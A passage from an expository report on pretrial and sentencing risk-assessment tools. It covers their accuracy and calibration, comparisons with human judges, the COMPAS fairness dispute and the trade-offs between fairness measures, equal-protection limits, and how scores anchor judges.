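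Newer methods have not clearly improved accuracy. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a 2022 review of machine-learning models for recidivism, reports a typical AUC of 0.74 and finds that simple logistic regression did about as well as more complex methods such as random forests. Slobogin wrote in 2026 that most risk assessment techniques have AUCs above 0.6 and very few exceed 0.75.

All of these figures measure how well a tool predicts recorded events among people who were released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that field studies rarely discuss how this selection might distort the results. They trust studies of missed court dates more than studies of rearrest, because missed dates depend less on how many police officers a city employs.

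### Calibration and drift

The AUC depends only on the order in which a tool ranks people. If a developer halved every estimate, so that a 60% risk became 30% and a 30% risk became 15%, the AUC would not change. To catch this kind of error, researchers check calibration. They group people by predicted risk and count how many in each group had the outcome. If a tool gave 200 people a 30% risk, about 60 of them should have had the outcome.

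Calibration matters a great deal to judges, who usually see one defendant at a time and must decide whether the risk is high enough to justify detention. Slobogin describes a tool from the foundation behind the PSA that sorts people into six groups, with observed rates of the predicted outcome rising from about 5% in the lowest group to about 30% in the highest. A judge who sees only the label "6 out of 6" might assume a much higher risk than one who knows that about 70% of people in that group do not have the predicted outcome.

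Very few validation studies report calibration, likely in part because many tools never give a probability. A COMPAS score only ranks people by risk, so researchers have no numerical forecast to check. In other assessments, which use structured professional judgement, evaluators consider a checklist of factors and then judge the overall risk themselves. They usually report it only as low, moderate or high, and those terms are often undefined.

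Checking calibration also takes more data, because each risk level needs enough people. If police rearrest 15 of the 50 people at one level, the observed rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%.

A tool can also lose its calibration over time. Suppose 30% of people with a certain score were rearrested when developers built the tool, but the rate falls to 20% after the county expands drug treatment. The tool will still show 30%, and judges may detain people they would have released if they had known the current rate. If risk falls in the same proportion for everyone, the AUC will barely change, so a study that reports only the AUC won't reveal the problem.

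Slobogin lists other causes of drift, including changes in the local population, crime rates and the number of people the police arrest. A new release policy can have a similar effect. If a county starts releasing people it used to hold, the tool has to score kinds of defendants who were rarely released in its training data. Slobogin recommends regular audits by independent bodies, and adds that human experts go out of date too. A psychologist who relies on years of experience may not know that the best predictors have changed, and auditors cannot check intuition the way they can check a tool.

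Many American courts are fairly new to pretrial tools. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) cites a 2019 survey in which close to two-thirds of jurisdictions used one and nearly half had introduced one in the previous five years. Any county that borrows a tool built on other counties' cases needs to check its calibration on local cases at the start, and again as conditions change.

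### What a group's rate says about one person

If a well-calibrated tool gives a defendant a 30% risk, about 30 of every 100 people with the same score had the outcome the tool predicts. The score does not show whether this defendant would be one of the 30. Data on another 10,000 people would make the 30% estimate more precise, but the court still could not tell which people with that score would have the outcome.

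Some American judges have concluded that such figures should not be used in individual cases. Slobogin quotes a Minnesota Supreme Court justice who called "statistics concerning the violent behavior of others" irrelevant, and notes that courts in Virginia, Tennessee and Indiana have excluded evidence about group risk because it was not individualised. Slobogin replies that almost all expert knowledge comes from studying other people. Psychiatrists generalise from other patients when they describe the typical symptoms of schizophrenia, and psychologists generalise from other witnesses when they explain why eyewitnesses make mistakes. If the court excludes the research, the judge will still generalise about people like the defendant, but from personal impressions.

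This is a good reply to the claim that group figures are irrelevant, but it doesn't settle which group to use, since everyone belongs to many. Suppose 100 people have a 30% risk score. Of the 40 with steady jobs, police rearrest 6, or 15%. Of the other 60, they rearrest 24, or 40%. All three percentages are correct, but a judge who knows that the defendant has a steady job should prefer the 15% figure.

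In practice, the judge knows about the job but has no table showing how much difference it makes, so has to guess. Slobogin cites research showing that evaluators who adjust a score in this way often make it less accurate. Some speculate, and others count a fact twice, such as a criminal record that the score already includes.

An expert can therefore properly tell a court that about 30 of 100 people with this score were arrested again within two years. Slobogin would bar the expert from saying that the defendant will reoffend, or even that he is "likely" to, unless research supports that word.

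### Online volunteers against COMPAS

Courts adopt these tools largely because they believe the tools predict better than people do, and for a long time research mostly supported this. One analysis of 41 studies found that statistical methods reliably beat human judgement at predicting a range of outcomes. Dressel and Farid (2018) reported an exception in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*.

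They recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from the Broward County data, covering sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. After each one, the participant predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years, and found out straight away whether the prediction was correct.

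On average, participants were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS. Pooling the answers of everyone who had judged the same defendant raised participants' accuracy to 67%, according to *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), Dartmouth's announcement of the study. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

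*Can Nonexperts Really Emulate Statistical Learning Methods?*, a published comment on the study, makes clear that the 67% is a result for groups. Bail judges usually decide alone, so the 62% for individuals is the fairer comparison. The two-fact formula's result is more damaging to COMPAS, because it suggests that the long questionnaire makes this prediction almost no more accurate.

The data were also a poor test of accuracy. About 48% of the defendants in the sample counted as recidivists, partly because of the error that Barenstein later found in ProPublica's file. The corrected rate for the full file is about 36%, so a rule that predicts nobody will reoffend would be right about 64% of the time, almost as often as COMPAS was in the study.

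In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 online participants. They used the same 1,000 defendants, but asked some participants to predict any rearrest and others to predict only violent rearrest, which is much rarer. They told everyone the base rate, paid more for better predictions, and chose at random who would get feedback after each answer. The table shows how often each method was right. For participants who got feedback, it covers only their last ten answers, after they had had time to learn.

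| | Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | Violent rearrest (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| The researchers' own statistical model | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting no rearrests | 52% | 89% |

The left-hand column confirms the 2018 result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think people probably did well in the original study because they got immediate feedback, but in this column, removing the feedback lowered their accuracy by only two percentage points. Feedback made a much bigger difference for violent rearrest. Without it, people kept overestimating the risk, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them that only 11% of defendants were rearrested for a violent crime. This problem didn't arise in the original study because nearly half of its defendants were recidivists.

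COMPAS easily beats people in the right-hand column, but it does no better than predicting that nobody will be rearrested. Rankings give a more useful comparison, so Lin and colleagues used two further sets of records, from the LSI-R, to compare how well participants and statistical models ranked people by risk. Participants who saw only a few basic facts about each person did about as well as the models. Others also read about each person's work, friends, drug use and the like. The models ranked people noticeably better with the extra facts, but the participants hardly improved.

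In one of these datasets, 9% of people on probation later went back to prison. When participants used the fuller descriptions, the half they rated riskiest contained 58% of those who went back, compared with about 50% for a half picked at random. The LSI-R's riskiest half contained 74%, and the riskiest half under the researchers' model contained 80%. The differences were smaller in the other dataset, where the figures were 57% for participants, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the model.

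Slobogin takes this as evidence that people predict badly when the information is noisy. That goes further than the experiment did, because all the extra facts were relevant to reoffending. Real case files also contain irrelevant and contradictory material, which could make people's predictions even worse. But the participants were not judges, and they never saw or heard the defendants.

Like the participants without feedback, judges rarely learn what happened to the people they released. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could ask judges to record their risk estimates and later send them the outcomes. This might stop judges from overestimating risk in general, but it would probably do less to help them tell which defendants are riskier.

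### How consistently judges decide

Studies suggest that judges use only a few factors, though they often say they weigh many. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which judges setting bail relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment on bail decisions, a rule with two factors best fit the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

Manchanda and colleagues looked for such rules among the 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They set aside the roughly 18% of decisions that fit none of a magistrate's best rules, then fitted a small decision tree to each magistrate's remaining cases. A decision tree is a short series of questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has a case pending, and these trees used at most five questions per decision. For 17 of the magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions.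 This somewhat overstates how well the trees fit, because the researchers had already removed the decisions that were hardest to explain.

Each magistrate was fairly predictable, but they followed different rules. Age mattered for all 21, and the number of previous warrants for 19, but the weight they gave to other facts varied widely. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the rules that best fitted two of the magistrates led to opposite decisions in 94% of cases.

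This is strong evidence that a young defendant's freedom can depend on which magistrate is on duty. It doesn't show which magistrate predicts better, because the researchers had no data on what defendants did after release. Some of the disagreement may come from values, since a strict magistrate may estimate the same risk as a lenient one but be more willing to detain people to prevent a new arrest. A shared risk score wouldn't remove that disagreement, though it might make it easier to see.

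### New York judges against an algorithm

Testing whether an algorithm predicts better than judges is hard, because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released (the selective labels problem) and because judges may care about more than risk. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) addressed both problems in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using bail cases from New York City. The law there required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct on release, so other aims, such as punishment, should have influenced their decisions less than at sentencing.

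New York also assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges faced similar mixes of defendants. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 70 of another 100. Of the strict judge's 70, 13 miss court or get arrested. The algorithm then picks the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, which also leaves 70. If only 9 of those 70 miss court or get arrested, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge. The researchers know how all 70 behaved because the lenient judge released them.

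This method can't show what would happen if the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained were released. For people like them, Kleinberg and colleagues ran the calculation under a range of assumptions about what judges might have seen that wasn't in the data. The estimate of how many fewer people the city could jail probably depends more on these assumptions, because it involves releasing people whom judges detained.

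Their algorithm was a machine-learning model that builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. In the simulation, jailing the same number of people but choosing them by the algorithm's ranking cut crime by up to 24.7%. The city could instead keep crime at the same level and jail up to 41.9% fewer people, but it could not achieve both gains in full. The main measure of "crime" was failure to appear in court, though the team also found reductions in every category of crime it examined, including violent crime.

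The study also found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. When stricter judges detained more people, the extra detainees came from all levels of predicted risk, not just the highest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people charged with something minor, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious.

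The researchers then trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions, without any information about how defendants later behaved. Following its predictions would have reduced crime more than the judges' actual decisions did, probably because the model kept the judges' general habits but left out their day-to-day inconsistency. If so, part of the gain from an algorithm comes from applying the same rule every time.

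Judges may have had good reasons for their decisions that the researchers couldn't see. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test for this and applied it to the same New York data. Roughly, the test checks whether any stable set of preferences, combined with private information and accurate beliefs about risk, could explain a judge's choices. Suppose a judge releases people from a group in which 40% go on to miss court, but detains people from another group in which at most 25% could have done so. Being generally strict or lenient can't explain both choices. The judge has therefore misjudged the risk, unless they had another legitimate reason to treat the groups differently.

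Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes about misconduct before trial. This is a minimum because the test counts choices as mistakes only if no plausible preferences can explain them. It doesn't show that the other judges predicted well. Results improved when an algorithm replaced judges only in the kinds of cases where they made these mistakes. Replacing judges in every case had mixed results, depending on how the city weighed missed court dates against unnecessary detention. This points towards using algorithms selectively, a more modest conclusion than many readers drew from the 2018 figures.

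### Why simulated gains may not appear in court

The New York gains depend on the court following the algorithm's ranking exactly. They also come from a model that the researchers built for the study and that no judge was using. A county that adopts a nine-item points table can't expect the same results. In the Wisconsin field trial, for example, the PSA's recommendations led to more wrong classifications than judges made without them.

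Weaker methods make simulated gains even harder to interpret. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of a Virginia sentencing tool in which the researchers assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. On that assumption, always following the tool's advice to divert people from prison would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, but slightly increased reoffending. If judges had noticed real warning signs in the people they imprisoned, reoffending would have increased by more than the study estimated.

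Judges can also override a tool's advice, and a simulation that doesn't allow this leaves out both their good overrides and their bad ones. The bad ones seem to be more common, at least in the bail courts that *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied, where 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

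## Testing whether errors fall equally on different groups

A tool that predicts better than most judges can still make its most harmful mistakes mainly about one group of people. Much of the research on this problem grew out of a dispute over COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida.

### What ProPublica counted

*Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), compared two people arrested for petty theft. One was an 18-year-old Black woman with a juvenile record for minor offences; she and a friend had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. The other was a 41-year-old white man who had shoplifted tools and had earlier served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS rated her risk of reoffending at 8 out of 10 and his at 3. Two years later, she had no new charges, and he was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

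The statistics behind the article matter more than its pair of cases, which prove little because journalists chose them for contrast. COMPAS also gives youth so much weight that an 18-year-old of any race will often get a higher risk score than a 41-year-old.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), Larson, Mattu and colleagues obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 from a county sheriff's office. The journalists kept the 11,757 people who had been scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 cases, they found mistakes in about 4%. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court.

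COMPAS scores of 1 to 4 are low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica's journalists grouped medium and high as "higher risk". They compared errors across 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
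| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low-risk label. The violence score showed the same pattern, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. Barenstein later found a mistake in ProPublica's data that inflated the base rates but barely changed the two error rates, so this finding still holds.

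The article also reported that COMPAS was right 61% of the time about crime in general and 20% of the time about violent crime. These figures are positive predictive values, the share of people flagged as likely to reoffend who were later arrested, though they are easily mistaken for overall accuracy. By the journalists' own counts, overall accuracy was 65% for any crime and 70% for violent crime. The 20% figure is low largely because only 11% of people in that comparison were arrested for a violent crime. People flagged for violence were still nearly twice as likely as average to be arrested for it.

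### The replies

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied in July 2016 that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. The company argued that a score is fair if it means the same thing for a Black defendant as for a white one. COMPAS roughly met that standard in ProPublica's own figures. Police rearrested 63% of the Black defendants labeled higher-risk and 59% of the white defendants with the same label.

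Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made a similar case in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They reanalysed 5,278 of the defendants and found that COMPAS ranked people about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. Rearrest rates were also similar at each risk level. They did not endorse COMPAS or the use of risk scores at sentencing.

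| COMPAS level | Black defendants rearrested | White defendants rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

They also objected that ProPublica had tested the recidivism scales on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had developed the scales for people on supervision after conviction. This is a fair point, but it counts more against Broward County, which was using the scales on people awaiting trial.

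Another objection was that ProPublica should not have treated medium scores as high. When Flores and colleagues counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap was therefore smaller in percentage points but larger as a ratio, nearly three to one. Larson and colleagues had already reported much the same result.

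A strict cut-off tends to magnify differences between groups, because a group whose scores are only somewhat higher on average can have several times as many people at the very top of the scale. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) illustrates this with COMPAS violence predictions. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors on average as white defendants, but their false positive rate was 2.9 times as high (14.2% against 4.9%).

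ProPublica had also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar records and the same later outcome. Flores and colleagues replied that a difference in average scores does not show bias if the groups also differ in how often they are rearrested. The 45% figure is also weak evidence because the journalists could not adjust for the questionnaire answers on work, education and drug use, so they could not tell how much of the difference those answers explained.

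### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica measured what share of people with no new arrest had been labeled higher-risk, while Northpointe measured what share of people labeled higher-risk were arrested again. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a simple formula relates the two rates.

Take a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of p. Police rearrest 1,000 × p of them, and the tool correctly flags a share of those equal to 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. The positive predictive value (PPV) then fixes the number of wrong flags. If it is 60%, every 60 correct flags come with 40 wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is the number of correct ones × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the wrong flags by the 1,000 × (1 − p) people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate (FPR):

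FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate but different base rates, only the first term differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
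| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 = 17% |

Northpointe would call the tool fair because 60% of the people labeled high-risk in each group are arrested again. But among people who are never rearrested, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk as those in group B, so ProPublica would call the tool biased.

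A developer could equalise the false positive rates at 17% and keep the PPV at 60%, but the tool would then miss 74% of the people rearrested in group A, compared with 40% in group B. The developer could instead equalise both error rates at 40%, but then the high-risk label would be right 60% of the time in group A and only 39% of the time in group B, so a judge would have to interpret it differently for each group.

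Under the formula, the gap in false positive rates in Broward County could have been smaller. It was as large as it was partly because COMPAS missed a much larger share of white recidivists than of Black ones. If COMPAS had missed 28% of recidivists in both groups, with the same PPVs as before, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 32% instead of 23%. The gap would have narrowed, but COMPAS would have wrongly flagged more white defendants and no fewer Black ones.

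Chouldechova also calculated how such a gap could affect sentences. Suppose a court gives everyone labelled low-risk 12 months and everyone labelled higher-risk 24. With ProPublica's error rates, among defendants who would not be rearrested, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants. Judges don't follow scores this mechanically, and they may treat the same score differently depending on race. If the higher-risk label brings extra help instead of extra punishment, the same gap favours Black defendants.

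### The same conflict without a cut-off

It might seem that a court could avoid the problem by giving judges a probability instead of a label. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it cannot. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a 30% score are arrested again, whichever group they belong to.
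- People who will be rearrested have the same average score in both groups.
- People who will not be rearrested have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the two groups have the same base rate. Suppose the average score is 60% for people who will be rearrested and 40% for people who won't, in both groups. Calibration requires each group's overall average to equal its base rate. In group A, where 50% of people are rearrested, the average is (0.5 × 60) + (0.5 × 40) = 50%, as required. In group B, where 30% are rearrested, it is (0.3 × 60) + (0.7 × 40) = 46%, which is too high. The only pair of averages that works for both groups is 100% and 0%, which is perfect prediction.

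When the base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions by giving everybody the same score, but such a tool would be useless. The researchers also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to risk estimates from any source, so a court would face the same conflict if it relied on judges' intuition instead.

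### Which measure matters

A court therefore has to decide which kind of equality it cares about. Berk, Heidari and colleagues count at least six kinds of fairness in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, and philosophers have listed more. One is statistical parity, which requires the tool to flag the same share of each group. Chouldechova finds it hard to justify for recidivism, since even a perfect predictor would fail it wherever base rates differ. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that statistical parity also conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ.

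*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) defends comparing error rates across groups. Hellman argues that Northpointe's measure concerns what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, while fairness is mostly about how to treat people. Treatment depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Airport security searches many harmless travellers to avoid missing one terrorist, whereas criminal courts let many guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. A state that weighed mistakes as airports do for Black defendants and as courts do for white defendants would treat the two groups unequally.

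Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. In the Broward data it is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. This gap looks like this kind of double standard, but Hellman accepts that it may not be one, because the ratio also depends on whom the police arrest. If they arrested people at random, the ratio would change even if the court's standard stayed the same. She treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect biased data or an earlier injustice, not as unfair in itself.

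Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, rejects equal false positive rates as a goal. When base rates differ and the scores are calibrated, the only way to equalise these rates is to set a different cut-off for each group. In Flores and colleagues' data, the false positive rates were 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants when medium scores counted as higher risk. To lower the rate for Black defendants to 22%, the county would have to raise their cut-off to somewhere in the medium band. Some white defendants would then be labelled higher risk while Black defendants with the same score and about the same chance of rearrest would not.

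Long also imagines a county that uses COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants who were never rearrested would receive the money more often than their white counterparts, so equalizing false positive rates would require making it harder for Black defendants to qualify. He concludes that fairness depends on setting the right cut-off for the decision and applying it to calibrated scores.

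Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* reaches a similar conclusion with an example in which nobody could suspect bias. Each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
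| Heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The base rates are equal and the predictor ignores which room people are in, yet it fails ten of the eleven statistical tests that Hedden considers, including Hellman's ratio and every test in the table. It passes only calibration. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50% and so harder to predict.

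Hedden and Long show that unequal error rates do not prove a tool unfair. Neither claims that COMPAS is fair, and Hedden accepts that race, unlike the room assignments in his example, affects the facts from which a tool makes its predictions. Calibration is too weak to be the only test. If 30% of group B reoffend, a developer could pass the test by giving every member a score of 30%, while ignoring information that would show the group's safest members to be low risk. A tool calibrated to arrests can also overstate offending among people whom police watch more closely. A court should check calibration in each group and investigate the cause of any large gap in error rates.

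### Women scored like men

COMPAS roughly passed the calibration test for race but failed it for sex. Larson and colleagues found that 47.5% of women with a high-risk score were arrested again within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who read the label the same way for everyone would have overestimated the danger from women. Northpointe sold a version designed for women, but Broward County did not use it.

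The reply by Flores and colleagues contains the same result, although it is about race. At the same COMPAS score and age, a woman's odds of rearrest were about 0.6 times a man's. If 60% of men with a certain score are rearrested, about 48% of women with that score would be. Chouldechova cites early studies that found a similar problem in the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a tool for people on federal supervision, which was calibrated by race but not by sex.

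A developer can correct this by including sex in the formula, or by converting women's points to risk levels with a separate table. Either change would make the scores more comparable between the sexes, but a man would then get a higher score than a woman with an identical record.

### When a gap could be chance

Small differences between groups can arise by chance, so an auditor should also calculate a margin of error for each figure. In ProPublica's data, the gap in false positive rates was 21 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points either way, which is too large a gap for chance to explain. The gap in PPV was about 4 points, with a margin of about 4, so it could be close to zero. If a small county had only 50 people without a new arrest in each group, the same 21-point gap would have a margin of about 18 points, and the county could not tell whether the problem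 was serious or minor.

In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) proposes testing many fairness measures in this way. Joshi divided recidivism data from the US National Institute of Justice into 250 parts and trained four kinds of model 250 times each, leaving out a different part each time to test the model on. Joshi then compared the results for Black and white people across the 250 tests.

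All four models wrongly predicted recidivism more often for Black people than for white people, by 4 to 9 percentage points. But among people the models labelled low risk, white people were less likely to reoffend than Black people, by 1 to 5 points. Joshi counts the first result as bias against Black people and the second as bias against white people. The two often occur together when the groups reoffend at different rates.

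The method probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Any two of the 250 training sets share nearly all their data, so the tests lack the independence that the statistics require. Large datasets also make tiny gaps statistically significant. For one model, Joshi found a significant difference in overall accuracy of only 0.7 points, which would hardly matter to a court. Flores and colleagues had similarly criticized ProPublica for drawing conclusions from a borderline result in a sample of more than 10,000 people. Auditors should therefore report the size of a gap and its margin of error, and courts should decide in advance how large a gap they will accept.

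### Ways to narrow the gap

Separate cut-offs are the most direct remedy. They need no new model, and officials can choose which measure to equalise. Their drawback, as Long describes, is that people with equal scores get different labels because of their group. The best cut-offs also depend on how a court values each outcome. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calculated them for COMPAS data under several sets of values, with and without a requirement that the labels be equally reliable for both races. With one set of values and no fairness requirement, the best single cut-off was a risk of only 15%, which would mean detaining many more people.

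Another remedy is to build the requirement into training, so that the computer looks for a formula that fits past cases well but also keeps the gap between groups small. Developers often let the training process use race but keep it out of the finished formula. Such a formula can narrow the gap only by changing the weight of facts that differ between the groups, such as the number of earlier arrests. Giving less weight to earlier arrests also lowers the scores of white defendants with long records, so this remedy is less precise than separate cut-offs.

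Hellman prefers to make the tool more accurate, which reduces both kinds of error. She suggests that using race to decide which other facts the formula counts could help. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict recidivism for white defendants but not for Black defendants. A formula that ignores race has to give housing the same weight for everyone, so it would overstate the risk for Black defendants without stable homes.

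A developer can also search for a less discriminatory model that is just as accurate. Black, Koepke and colleagues, a group of legal scholars and computer scientists, argue that several equally accurate models almost always exist for a given prediction problem. The RisCanvi researchers found 78 such models for Catalonia's prisons and chose them partly for their small gaps between groups. This is the easiest remedy to defend, because an agency has little excuse for keeping a larger gap when it could have a smaller one without losing accuracy. But under Chouldechova's formula, some gap in the error rates will remain if base rates differ and the label is equally reliable in both groups.

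### How much fairness costs

The other remedies may make predictions less accurate. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) uses the Broward data to argue that the trade-off between public safety and common definitions of fairness can be large. A court that moves its cut-offs to equalise error rates will release some people who have a higher risk of rearrest than others it detains.

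Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that this calculation is flawed because it measures accuracy against rearrests, which partly reflect where police look. In the earlier example of two neighbourhoods, people reoffended equally often in both, but police arrested twice as many in one. A tool that gave both neighbourhoods the same average risk would predict reoffending more accurately but look less accurate when tested on arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained models with fairness constraints on the COMPAS data and concluded that the constraints did not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters.

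Their criticism of using arrests to measure crime is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. They note that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, as opposed to who gets arrested. Without such data, nobody can show that the constrained models predict crime better, or say how much of the gap in arrests comes from policing. Policing's share probably varies by offence, since police have more choice about whom to stop and search for drugs than about whether to investigate a reported robbery. The loss of accuracy from fairness constraints is therefore uncertain and may be much smaller than the 2017 paper suggests, but it hasn't been shown to be zero.

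They also report that models like COMPAS make the racial bias in their training data worse. However, they describe ProPublica's file as the data that trained COMPAS, when it actually records what happened to people COMPAS had already scored. The finding therefore applies to new models trained on that file, and it is weaker evidence about how COMPAS itself was built.

### What equal-protection law allows

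In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of equal protection limits these remedies. When a government treats people differently by race, courts apply strict scrutiny. The government must show that its policy is narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose, and it usually loses. Courts are much more lenient towards a policy that does not mention race but affects racial groups unequally. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a challenger to such a policy has had to prove that the government intended to discriminate.

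This makes it hard to challenge a tool like COMPAS on equal protection grounds. The tool does not use race as an input, so a court would probably not strike it down for having a false positive rate twice as high for Black defendants. A county that tried to close the gap with separate cut-offs for Black and white defendants would be much more likely to lose in court. Hellman herself compares such a rule to letting juries convict Black defendants on weaker evidence than white ones, which would plainly be unequal treatment.

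Hellman argued in 2020 that the law leaves more room for using race inside a formula. In her view, a racial classification only sometimes amounts to unequal treatment, so only some uses should face strict scrutiny. Using race to decide whether unstable housing is a good predictor could be lawful, because the aim is to judge each person more accurately. In 2023, however, the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, and a state that relied on her argument today would be taking a serious legal risk. Searching for a less discriminatory model is probably safer, because the finished formula would treat two people with the same record alike, whatever their race.

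Courts apply a less demanding test to sex-specific scores. The government must show that treating men and women differently substantially serves an important purpose, and statistics alone may not be enough. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, although the state had shown that police arrested more young men than young women for drunk driving. A state defending a separate scale for women would have a stronger case than Oklahoma did, because a single scale exaggerates women's risk and could keep some of them in jail longer.

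## Putting the score in front of a judge

A score affects a defendant only if the judge acts on it. The best-known worry is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence should count against it. This could be especially harmful in court, because bail hearings often last only a few minutes, the public blames judges who release dangerous people, and a wrongly detained defendant never gets to prove the forecast wrong. Judges may also count a fact twice, once in the score and once when they read the file, or follow the score more readily for defendants of one race than another.

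On the other hand, judges are usually free to ignore the score, and much of the evidence suggests that they often do.

### Anchoring on a number

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, even if it is irrelevant. This effect, called anchoring, is hard to detect in court because a judge who moves towards an accurate score may simply be learning from it. Incorrect numbers provide the clearest test. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a study of sentencing guidelines, which suggest a sentence based on the offence and the defendant's record. Officials sometimes miscalculated the suggested sentence, and judges' sentences moved towards the mistaken figure.

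Another test is to compare people on either side of a cut-off. In the mid-Atlantic city where Angelova and colleagues studied bail decisions, the tool recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for new crime. People just below and just above the line between 5 and 6 have almost the same number of points, but the release rate was nearly 14 percentage points lower just above it. The report showed judges only the 5 or the 6, so they could easily have overestimated the difference in risk.

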